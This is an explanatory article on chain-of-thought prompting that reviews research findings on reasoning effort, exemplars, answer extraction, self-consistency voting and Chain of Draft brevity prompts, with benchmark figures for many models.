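The net change was small because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With the 14-billion-parameter model, reasoning turned about 26 failures into passes and about 29 passes into failures. Across the five sizes of Qwen3, 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Reasoning tended to help with requirements that involve counting or coordinating the whole response, and to hurt with requirements for exact local form, where one stray punctuation mark means failure.

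Senthil Kumar drew up these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally make the pattern suspect, but the same pattern appeared in four models from another family, Hunyuan. Reasoning raised their scores by 11 to 20 points on the planning requirements and lowered them by 5 to 10 on exact form. Longer answers explain much of the harm, since they leave more room for mistakes. When Senthil Kumar compared only Qwen3 answers of similar length, the loss on exact form shrank from 8.5 points to about 2.

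Having the model review its draft can help recover the loss. When Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B review its own response, its score rose from 57.7% with steps to 74.3%, well above the 63.6% it got by answering directly. The same method lowered the score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A few lines of code can check an exact requirement, such as "no commas", more reliably than either model.

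### Small models

*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) still quotes the 2022 threshold of about 100 billion parameters for chain of thought to help, which is out of date as a general rule. The smallest Hunyuan model has 1.8 billion parameters, and reasoning raised its overall IFEval score by 1.7 points and its score on planning requirements by 20.1 points. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the falling threshold to better methods and to fine-tuning on chains of thought.

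Small models may still be more erratic. The smallest Qwen3 model lost more from reasoning than the larger Qwen3 models did, and more of its results flipped. But a model's training is now a better guide than its parameter count for deciding whether to ask for steps.

### What the request itself adds

The research so far mostly concerns whether reasoning helps. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School tested the effect of asking for it. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each model every question 25 times per prompt. One prompt told the model to give only the answer, another told it to think step by step, and a third added no instruction.

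Among the five ordinary models, "think step by step" beat the answer-only prompt by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini gained 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Responses took 35% to 600% longer.

Asking for steps also made three of the five models less consistent. Meincke and colleagues measured the share of questions that each model got right all 25 times. That share fell for three models, by as much as 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o.

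The average can rise while this count falls. Suppose asking for steps raises a model's success rate on a hard question from 20% to 60% but lowers it on an easy one from 100% to 95%. The average rises from 60% to 77.5%, but the chance of getting the easy question right 25 times in a row drops from 100% to about 28% (0.95²⁵). Someone who needs a correct answer every time may therefore prefer the prompt with the lower average.

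These gains look less impressive when the baseline is the prompt with no instruction, because many of the ordinary models wrote some reasoning without being asked. Part of the apparent benefit of asking for steps therefore comes from the harm done by demanding a bare answer. The comparison is imperfect, since Meincke and colleagues also dropped the required answer format from the prompt with no instruction. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives an example with Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, which wrote a complete and correct solution when the prompt contained only the problem. The paper raises the possibility that a CoT prompt now interferes with a solution the model would have found in its own way.

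Asking for steps barely changed the three reasoning models' scores. o3-mini gained 2.9 points, o4-mini gained 3.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. Responses took 20% to 80% longer, which added about 10 to 20 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became less consistent, as the share of questions it got right all 25 times fell by 13.1 points.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that some reasoning models work through a question first even when the prompt tells them to answer directly. The Wharton figures therefore show the effect of one sentence on models that were already reasoning, and don't show that reasoning is useless for these models. The figures come from a single benchmark and from models that have since been replaced, but there is little reason to expect the sentence to help models with more training in reasoning any more than it helped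 these.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, October 2026) tested only GPT-4o-mini, which gained least among the ordinary models. It examined whether additions to the prompt other than CoT help. Its prompts asked for bare answers, and Krazius and colleagues leave CoT to future work. Over six datasets, GPT-4o-mini averaged 74.5% with the plain instruction, 77.8% with 200 exemplars, and 78.3% with five exemplars chosen to resemble each question. The best set-up was not significantly better than the runner-up on any dataset.

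Krazius and colleagues never got GPT-4o-mini above 66% on elementary mathematics, whatever they added to the prompt. Asking for steps usually brings a large gain on this kind of task, so adding hundreds of answers without steps looks like a poor substitute for letting the model write out its reasoning.

### What reasoning returns for its cost

With current models, the choice is usually how much reasoning to pay for. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, collected 151 results from 27 model configurations on seven benchmarks, many of them from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They propose a simple measure of return:

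score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without, in points) / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without)

If reasoning adds five points of accuracy and uses five times as many tokens, the score is 1, which Wani and colleagues treat as breaking even. That threshold is a convention, and an extra point of accuracy is worth far more in a medical application than in sorting support emails.

The kind of task predicted the return better than its difficulty did. Returns were highest on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and averaged above 1 for programming. They were low on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where the answer often depends on whether the model knows a particular fact. This fits with what Sprague and colleagues found by prompting older models. Wani and colleagues work for Lenovo, which has an interest in selling hardware to run models on customers' premises. However, the score doesn't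 include prices, so that interest doesn't affect the comparison between tasks.

Wani and colleagues found that reasoning produced good average gains on IFBench, another test of instruction-following. This seems to contradict the IFEval results. The difference may be because their models are newer, or because IFBench contains more of the planning requirements that reasoning helps with, but no one has directly tested either explanation yet.

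Raising the effort setting brings less and less. These are some of the transitions they report:

| Model and change of effort | Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | AIME 2025 | +2.3 points | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | MMLU-Pro | +1.5 points | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.5 points | 3.3 | 1.0 |
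| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to maximum | GPQA Diamond | −1.7 points | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Judging by the MMLU-Pro figures, GPT-5.2 used nearly six times as many tokens to gain 1.5 points. The falls in accuracy are weaker evidence. A drop of 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond is three or four questions out of 198, and half a point on LiveCodeBench could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that maximum effort often helps very little than that it does harm.

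The models without reasoning in these comparisons may also have written visible steps in their answers. The comparisons therefore measure what extra reasoning adds to an ordinary response, which is a smaller difference than the one between writing steps and writing none. That smaller difference is usually the relevant one for someone paying for the model, since reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of the runs that used reasoning.

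### What the developers advise

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which covers o3 and o4-mini, advises against chain-of-thought prompts for reasoning models because "think step by step" may not help and sometimes hinders. OpenAI gives no figures, but the small effects in the Wharton study are consistent with its advice. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired outcome and letting the model choose how to reach it. Old prompts often prescribe the process in too much detail, which can make the answers mechanical.

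OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* no longer advises asking the model for steps. It covers when the model should ask questions, how it should write and how much it should test its code, and leaves the amount of reasoning to the effort setting. For GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI suggests starting at medium effort and going higher only if the improvement justifies the time and tokens.

Asking for steps can still be worthwhile when a model's built-in reasoning is switched off, though the same prompt can be useless when it is on. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all allow reasoning to be switched off. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reports OpenAI's view that prompts can still push GPT-5.1, an earlier model, towards more careful reasoning in its "none" mode. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* likewise recommended traditional chain-of-thought prompting for Claude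 with thinking turned off.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **Try the bare task first.** Give the model a few typical examples with no request for steps and no ban on them. See whether the response contains working, and whether the provider's usage figures list reasoning tokens. If the model already reasons, leave the request out and adjust the effort setting.

2. **If it doesn't reason, look at the task.** Mathematics, logic, programming and anything that requires tracking several intermediate results are good candidates for steps. Turn on built-in reasoning if the model has it, and otherwise ask for steps in the prompt. (The wording, and whether to add exemplars, is a separate choice.) If the task is pure calculation, let the model write and run code.

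3. **Start with little or no reasoning for recall and recognition.** If the answer is a fact the model either knows or doesn't, or a pattern that is hard to put into words, begin with a direct answer or the lowest effort. Move up only if the results improve.

4. **Check exact requirements separately.** Where the output must have a precise form, keep whatever reasoning the content needs and have a program check the form. The model can then correct the responses that fail.

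5. **Compare the options on real examples.** Run each example several times, and record how often the model is right on average, how often it is right every time, and what each run costs. Suppose steps raise accuracy from 80% to 84% over 1,000 questions and add 10 seconds to each. That is 40 more right answers for 10,000 seconds, or about four minutes of extra waiting for each one. Four minutes is very little if a wrong answer means a faulty contract, but too much if it means a support email in the wrong folder.

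## Writing a prompt that draws out the steps

A prompt can ask for steps by using exemplars or only an instruction, and either a person or a model can write the exemplars. The prompt can also specify how to break the problem up. Afterwards, a program usually has to find the answer in the response, and it may be worth generating several responses and taking a vote on their answers.

One GSM8K problem can illustrate all these choices. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip with two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far does he ride between them? The second stop is at mile 45, so the answer is 25 miles. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes a response in which PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, without subtracting the last 15 miles.

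### Exemplars or an instruction

For Henry's problem, the instruction could be "Let's think step by step". The exemplars would be other word problems with worked solutions, such as the one about tennis balls.

With the models of 2022, exemplars were worth writing. In the GSM8K tests by Kojima and colleagues, prompts with eight exemplars scored higher than the instruction alone, and combining the two raised the score further, to 51.5%. Prompts with only two exemplars scored 41.3%, barely higher than the instruction alone.

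The quality of the exemplars could matter more than their number. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tested prompts on GSM8K with OpenAI's code-davinci-002. One simple exemplar about apples scored 60.9%, almost the same as the eight from Wei and colleagues (61.2%). Four carefully worked problems from GSM8K's own training set scored 68.6%. In an earlier draft, one of those four stopped a step early and gave a customer's bill ($17) instead of her change ($3), which lowered the score by nearly six points, to 62.8%.

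Some newer models do better without exemplars. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K: Mistral AI's mathematics model Mathstral, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the human-written exemplars, they picked 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of GSM8K's training problems at random. They averaged each set-up over ten runs. The table shows the best result for each kind of prompt, which slightly favours the exemplars because they had five set-ups to choose from and the first two prompts had only one each.

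| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Human-written exemplars | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| The model's own solutions as exemplars | 83.6% | 89.6% | 77.7% |
| Its own solutions, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Human-written exemplars lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points, while the one-line instruction raised it by two. The exemplars raised Llama's score by 13 points, but the instruction did as well and took far less work. The results for Qwen2.5 are the least clear. Pushkin and colleagues write that human-written exemplars never took its score above 83.4%, five points below its score when given only the problem, but their full results include a set-up with such exemplars that scored 87.6%, only one point below.

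They attribute the loss to distraction, since the model has to copy an unfamiliar style and layout while it solves the problem. The fourth row supports this explanation, because nearly all of the loss disappeared when the exemplars were Mathstral's own solutions.

These are small models from 2024, and GSM8K is a single benchmark of easy arithmetic. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on both GSM8K and the harder MATH set. All their prompts told the model to reason step by step, so they measured what exemplars add to that instruction. For most of the newer models, exemplars added little or nothing, whichever of several methods was used to select them. Even exemplars with solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 rarely beat the instruction alone. Exemplars did clearly help Llama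 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and the very small Llama 3.2 1B. The 2022 advice to include exemplars was probably right for the models available then.

Cheng and colleagues think that strong models mostly ignore exemplars, because replacing half the words in them with "XXX" usually made little difference. But Mathstral did worse with exemplars, which is hard to explain if it ignored them. The results may differ because Cheng and colleagues' prompts already included instructions on how to respond, whereas Pushkin and colleagues relied on the exemplars to show this. Mathstral may also be unusually easy to distract. Cheng and colleagues found that exemplars could lead another Mistral model, Ministral 8B, to oversimplify its reasoning.

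With a recent model, the instruction alone is the better starting point for Henry's problem. Exemplars are still useful with an old or very small model, or for showing a format that is hard to describe.

### Whose exemplars

A model can write the exemplars itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, introduced a method called Auto-CoT that needs only a collection of questions, without answers:

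1. A program converts each question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions get similar lists, and sorts the questions into groups, usually eight.
2. In each group, it takes the question nearest the centre and has the model answer it after "Let's think step by step".
3. It keeps the question and response as an exemplar if the question has at most 60 tokens and the working at most five steps. Otherwise it tries the next nearest question.
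4. It puts the finished exemplars, one from each group, in front of every new question.

Auto-CoT does not check that its exemplars are right. In 2022 it still matched or beat hand-written exemplars on all ten datasets that Zhang and colleagues tried with text-davinci-002, scoring 47.9% against 46.9% on GSM8K. The comparison slightly favoured Auto-CoT, because it built new exemplars for every dataset, while one hand-written set served five of the six arithmetic datasets. With Codex, another OpenAI model, Auto-CoT scored higher than the hand-written exemplars on GSM8K but lower on MultiArith, with 93.2% against 96.8%.

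The groups are there because a simpler method failed. Zhang and colleagues first gave each MultiArith question the most similar other questions as exemplars. This scored 82.8%, compared with 86.2% for random exemplars. For example, one problem asks how long a chef will take to cook the rest of his 13 potatoes if he has already cooked 5 and each takes 6 minutes. The model correctly calculated 48 minutes, but then misread "the rest" and added the 30 minutes already spent, answering 78. It made the same mistake with other numbers of potatoes. A new potato question therefore came with several exemplars containing this mistake, and the model repeated it. Of 128 questions that the model had got wrong with the instruction alone, 47% stayed wrong with similar exemplars and 26% with random ones.

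Similar exemplars help if their working is right. When the exemplars had human-written solutions from the training set, the model scored 39.7% on a set of algebra questions with similar exemplars and 36.2% with random ones. Other questions about trips are therefore good exemplars for Henry's problem if someone has checked their solutions. If the model wrote the solutions and left out the last leg each time, they will lead it to answer 40.

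Later methods refine the model's exemplars further. *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (2024) describes ECHO, which repeatedly rewrites the steps of one exemplar using the others as context, to make the exemplars more uniform. Such refinement may not help newer models much. Pushkin and colleagues kept only model-written solutions that reached the right final answer, which requires a set of problems with known answers. They then tried cutting off stray text and dropping solutions with gaps in the reasoning. For the solutions written after "Let's think step by step", this extra cleanup raised or lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

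### Laying down a breakdown

PaLM got Henry's problem wrong because it skipped the question of where the second stop was. Least-to-most prompting, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the model list such questions first.

The first prompt contains examples of problems split into simpler questions, followed by the new problem. For Henry's problem, the model might output the question "How far into the trip was Henry's second stop?" The second prompt contains examples of solved sub-questions, then Henry's problem and this sub-question, which the model answers with 45 miles. A program adds that answer and the next question to the prompt. In this case the next question is the original one, and the model only has to subtract 20 from 45. For short problems, a single prompt can cover both stages.

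The most famous result for least-to-most prompting comes from SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into actions, in this case one jump and three looks. On commands that need long sequences of actions, code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with ordinary chain of thought. In another test, the model had to join the last letters of 12 words after seeing exemplars with two or three words. It scored 74.0% with least-to-most prompting and 31.8% with ordinary chain of thought. Using eight exemplars instead of two raised the chain-of-thought score only to 38.4%.

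On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting with one exemplar raised accuracy only slightly over ordinary chain of thought, from 60.9% to 62.4%. The gain came mainly from problems of five or more steps, where accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2%. Accuracy fell slightly on two-step problems like Henry's. With the better set of exemplars, least-to-most prompting no longer helped, scoring 68.0% against 68.6% for chain of thought.

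A list of words can be split mechanically, but most of the difficulty in a word problem is finding the right way to split it. Zhou and colleagues found that when a person supplied the breakdown, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously failed. They also found that exemplars of splitting one kind of problem help little with another. Exemplars that break down word problems about apples, for instance, don't show a model how to approach a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

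Prescribing the steps is therefore most useful when the user knows something about the procedure that the model doesn't, such as the order in which an insurer checks a claim. Otherwise, a current model can probably work out the steps itself, and OpenAI's advice against prescribing the process in too much detail applies.

### Reading out the answer

Suppose the model solves Henry's problem and ends with "He rode 25 miles between the stops, out of 60." A program that takes the last number as the answer will record 60, though a person would read it as 25.

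Cheng and colleagues found this fault in widely used software for testing models. Their prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box, using a mathematical formatting command, but the software took the last number in the response. Exemplars seemed to help under this scoring. Once Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the box, the instruction alone beat every prompt with exemplars in that comparison. The exemplars had mainly been getting the models to end their responses in a way the software could read. Even exemplars with the question and working blanked out helped somewhat, as long as they kept the words "So the answer is".

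Pushkin and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 show how large the distortion can be. They extracted answers from the same solutions twice, once with a fixed pattern that accepted only a number after four hash marks, the way GSM8K's own solutions end, and once with a second prompt that asked the model to state its final answer as a single number. The last column below divides the score under the fixed pattern by the share of responses in which the pattern found a valid answer.

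| Exemplars | Score, fixed pattern | Score, second prompt | No valid answer under the pattern | Right among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% | 96.5% | 86% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% | 82.4% | 84% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% | 39.9% | 88% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% | 16.1% | 87% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% | 4.6% | 85% |

Qwen2.5 was right about 86% of the time regardless of the number of exemplars. Its fixed-pattern scores were low with few exemplars and rose with more because the extra exemplars taught it to type four hash marks, not to do arithmetic. By the second prompt's scores, it did slightly worse with 16 exemplars than with one.

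Stating the format in the prompt makes the two scores nearly equal. With one exemplar and an instruction about the format, Qwen2.5 scored 83.3% under the fixed pattern and 83.4% under the second prompt. The latter is 3.5 points below the 86.9% it reached without the instruction, so the instruction itself may have hurt performance somewhat.

A model's score depends on the prompt and the extraction rule as well as on the model's ability. It helps to keep the full responses, so that they can be rescored with a better rule, and to count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. If a score jumps when the prompt changes, the first thing to check is whether the number of unreadable answers fell.

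Using a second prompt to extract the answer can also affect the result. Pushkin and colleagues print Llama's response to a problem about mixing two drinks. It starts with a wrong answer of 16 litres, reaches the correct 15, moves on to 14 and then returns to 16. A rule that takes the first number gets 16. A second prompt has the model generate an answer again, which could be any of the three. The model can therefore be credited with an answer that a reader would not have taken from its original response.

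The prompt can also make a new method look better than it is. Mistral AI reported 77.1% on GSM8K for Mathstral. Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce that figure with exemplars, but they got 86.1% with one sentence instead. A method that raises Mathstral from 74% to 84% may therefore only have undone the damage from the exemplars. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) argue that gains across the field may likewise come from the prompt or the structure of the benchmark, without any improvement in general reasoning.

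For everyday use, the simplest approach is to ask the model to put its answer alone on the last line, in a fixed format. If that line is missing, the program reading the output should query the model again instead of guessing the answer.

### Asking several times and taking a vote

The 2022 experiments mostly used greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token. Wang and colleagues proposed a method called self-consistency, which instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so that the same prompt produces different chains of reasoning. A program then extracts the final answer from each chain and picks the most common one.

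On Henry's problem, PaLM's greedy response was 40. One sampled response calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. A majority vote over these three answers would give 25, two to one.

In symbols, for m responses with final answers a₁, …, aₘ, the method chooses

â = the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if response i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. The share of votes for an answer estimates its total probability over all the working that the model might write, p(answer | question). Greedy decoding follows only one line of working, which may be a bad one even when most others lead to the right answer.

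With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%, and code-davinci-002's from 60.1% to 78.0%. UL2, a weak model with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. PaLM gained less than two points on CommonsenseQA. Most of the benefit usually came from the first five or ten samples. Weighting the votes by the probability of each response didn't help, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

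The arithmetic of voting is simple if the samples are independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6. A majority of five is right if three, four or five samples are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

If each sample is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68% of the time with five samples, 75% with eleven, and about 90% with 41. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the same formula gives 32% for five samples, so voting lowers accuracy.

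When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among the others. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states that the method assumes several lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different answers.

The assumption fails when the samples make the same mistake, as with the potatoes. The 60% in the example may be an average over very different questions. If the model is always right on 60% of them and always wrong on the rest, all five samples agree every time and voting changes nothing. Suppose instead that each sample is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. The average is still 60%, but a vote of five gets 99% of the first half right and 16% of the second, or 58% overall. Voting makes the model slightly less accurate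 here because it reinforces whatever answer the model tends to give.

In practice, errors are strongly correlated, even across different prompts. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems wrong with the instruction alone and 182 wrong with eight exemplars. If the two sets of errors were independent, about 25 problems would be in both (183 × 182 / 1,319), but 91 were. This overlap, more than three times the number expected by chance, limits how many errors a vote can correct, although Cheng and colleagues stress how many errors the prompts did not share. A faulty extraction rule also limits voting, since it may misread every sample in the same way.

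Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was higher on questions where more of the samples agreed, so a user could send questions with divided votes to a person. A unanimous vote can still be wrong, because all the samples may misread the question in the same way.

Voting also works only if a program can compare the answers and count "25" and "25 miles" as the same vote. A set of essays or plans has no obvious majority. Generating five samples takes about five times as much compute as generating one, which was a small amount when a chain of thought ran to a few sentences but is a large amount when it runs to thousands of tokens. A reasoning model that already checks its work and tries other approaches within one response probably gains less from voting than PaLM did, so it makes sense to compare five samples with a single response at a higher effort setting.

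A vote can't help if almost every attempt goes wrong early. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and about 60% of its chains could no longer reach 24 after the first step. Their method has the model propose several next steps, rate how promising each partial solution looks, and continue from the best five. This raised the success rate from 4% to 74%. It cost 74 cents per puzzle, whereas 100 separate chains cost 47 cents and included a correct solution for 49% of the puzzles. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% on the same game with fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts. On 100 GSM8K problems, a simpler version of Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 86% to 90%. Yao and colleagues estimate that their method generally uses 5 to 100 times as many tokens as a chain of thought, and recommend it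 only for tasks on which an ordinary chain does poorly.

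## Asking for short drafts instead of full explanations

Voting over many responses uses more tokens to reduce errors. Someone who answers thousands of simple questions a day, or has a customer waiting for each answer, may prefer to use fewer tokens and accept more errors. The best-known prompt for this is Chain of Draft (CoD), which asks for steps but limits each one to about five words.

### The five-word limit

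In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) took the idea from people's rough notes, which contain the results needed for the next step without the explanation. They instruct the model to think step by step but keep only a minimal draft of each step, five words at most, and to put the answer after four hash marks.

In the paper's example, Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some to Denny and now has 12, and the problem is to find how many he gave away. An ordinary chain of thought takes six numbered lines to restate the problem, introduce the subtraction, set it up and carry it out. The short draft is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8."

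No software enforces the word limit by counting words or cutting steps short, and it isn't obvious how many words an equation has. Xu and colleagues call the limit a guideline. They also wrote a draft by hand for every example in the prompt, so the prompt demonstrates the style as well as describing it.

Earlier methods limit the whole answer instead. Concise Thoughts, from 2024, gives every question the same token budget. TALE, from the same year, asks the model to estimate how many tokens a question needs, then puts that number into a second prompt. Xu and colleagues object that one budget can't suit every task, that the estimate requires an extra call, and that models often overshoot a budget that is too tight. Chain of Draft limits the length of each step but not the number of steps, so a problem that needs ten steps can still use ten. The simplest alternative is to write "be concise"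 in the prompt without setting a limit.

### The first results

Xu and colleagues tested two models from 2024 on four kinds of task, with examples in every prompt. The date and sports questions test common knowledge, and the coin task asks which side of a coin is up after four people have each turned it over or left it alone.

| Task | Model | Accuracy, full steps | Accuracy, drafts | Tokens, full steps | Tokens, drafts | Drafts as share of full steps |
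|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 95.4% | 91.1% | 205 | 44 | 21% |
| GSM8K | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 91.4% | 190 | 40 | 21% |
| Dates | GPT-4o | 90.2% | 88.1% | 76 | 30 | 40% |
| Dates | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.0% | 89.7% | 173 | 31 | 18% |
| Sports | GPT-4o | 95.9% | 98.3% | 29 | 15 | 52% |
| Sports | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.2% | 97.3% | 189 | 14 | 7.6% |
| Coin flips | GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 52 | 17 | 32% |
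| Coin flips | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 135 | 19 | 14% |

On GSM8K, switching from full steps to short drafts lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 95.4% to 91.1%, nearly doubling its errors from 4.6 to 8.9 per hundred questions. Claude's errors rose from 4.2 to 8.6 per hundred. But drafts also reduced the tokens GPT-4o used per correct answer from 215 (205.1 / 0.954) to 48 (43.9 / 0.911), and its average response time fell from 4.2 seconds to 1.0. Whether error rate or tokens per correct answer is the better measure depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

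The abstract's headline figure, that Chain of Draft uses "as little as only 7.6% of the tokens", comes from one row of the table, for Claude on the sports questions. GPT-4o's drafts on the same questions were about as short, but they were 52% as long as its full explanations. The 7.6% is so low mostly because Claude's full explanations were more than six times as long as GPT-4o's. For arithmetic, a saving of about 80%, as on GSM8K, is a better guide.

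The coin task adds little evidence about accuracy, because both models got everything right with either prompt.

### Without exemplars, and on small models

Xu and colleagues also report that their method does badly in two settings. One is prompting without exemplars. In this setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.5% on GSM8K with drafts, compared with 90.4% with full steps and 61.9% with direct answers. GPT-4o scored 84.4% with drafts and 94.8% with full steps. The drafts also grew to about 75 tokens, nearly twice their length with exemplars.

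Models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer also lost a lot of accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B dropped from 70.7% to 52.5%, and Zoom's own 2.3-billion-parameter model dropped from 77.7% to 50.9%. Xu and colleagues suspect that models were trained on too little text in this clipped style, and suggest fine-tuning them on drafts.

Other short prompts, however, worked well without exemplars. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tried 31 prompts, most of them meant to shorten the steps, on 500 GSM8K questions and two harder sets of math problems. Some of their GSM8K results appear below with those of Xu and colleagues.

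| Prompt, no exemplars | GPT-4o | Tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full steps (Xu) | 94.8% | 278 | 90.4% | 249 |
| Five words per step (Xu) | 84.4% | 76 | 65.5% | 74 |
| "Think step-by-step" (Lee) | 92.8% | 266 | 97.0% | 200 |
| "Be concise" (Lee) | 96.6% | 190 | 97.4% | 136 |
| "Do not use proper grammar" (Lee) | 95.8% | 71 | 97.8% | 111 |
| "Only use numbers or equations" (Lee) | 97.4% | 76 | 96.0% | 66 |

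Claude wrote slightly fewer tokens when restricted to numbers and equations than when restricted to five words a step, and scored 30 points higher. The two studies probably used different releases of the models. Answer extraction may also explain part of the gap, since Xu and colleagues asked for the answer after hash marks and Lee and colleagues asked for it on a labelled last line. Even so, the failure without exemplars looks like a problem with one prompt's wording or its scoring, and isn't good evidence that short steps need exemplars.

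The result for equations also differs from the one in 2022, when writing only an equation before the answer hardly helped on GSM8K. The newer prompt allows several equations in sequence, and the newer models are much better at turning a question into the first equation.

### Drafts for software

Mathematics suits short drafts because an equation can express a lot in a few tokens. In *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering*, Yang (2025) tested them on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source projects that each require a change to existing code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an average of 1,188 tokens with full steps, 658 with five-word drafts, and 277 when it wrote the code directly. The drafts used 55% of the tokens that full steps did, far more than 7.6%.

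Yang attributes the smaller saving to the complexity of software, but a simpler cause is that the response has to contain the code itself, which a brevity prompt can't remove. If the code takes about 277 tokens under every prompt, a response with no reasoning would still be 23% as long as the full one. Subtracting the code leaves 381 tokens of reasoning in the drafts and 911 in the full version, so the drafts cut the reasoning by nearly 60%.

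The evidence on quality is weaker. Another language model gave about 50 of the code changes scores out of 10 for correctness, security, readability and other qualities. Full steps averaged 8.7, drafts 8.2 and direct answers 6.5. Yang concludes that drafts keep over 90% of the quality, but by that measure even direct answers keep 75%. Researchers usually evaluate SWE-bench changes by running the project's own tests on the changed code. Yang leaves this to future work, so it is unclear how many more bugs drafts left unfixed than full steps did.

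A variant in which the model wrote a draft, assessed it in five words and then refined it scored 8.6 using 797 tokens. With so few examples, the ranking of the variants could easily change. Yang also describes cases where drafts left out something important, such as a security fix that did not work through the possible attacks on a database. The missing explanation may also make such a change harder for a person to review.

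### How far reasoning can shrink

Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against response length for all 31 prompts and found that most lay close to a single curve. Responses in bullet points, without spaces, in Chinese or with bad grammar all had roughly the accuracy predicted by their length. On harder problem sets, accuracy starts to fall sooner as responses get shorter. GPT-4o lost only two points on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro when it dropped proper grammar and cut its response from 585 tokens to 189. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.8% when it used only numbers and equations.

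Their explanation is that each question has a "token complexity", a minimum length below which the model fails and above which it succeeds. In symbols, a response of t tokens to question i is right exactly when

t ≥ τᵢ

where τᵢ is the threshold for that question and that model. For one MATH problem, Claude got the answer right with nearly every prompt that produced more than about 53 tokens and wrong with nearly every prompt that produced fewer. Across models and datasets, the best threshold for each question correctly sorted 90% to 97% of the responses into right and wrong.

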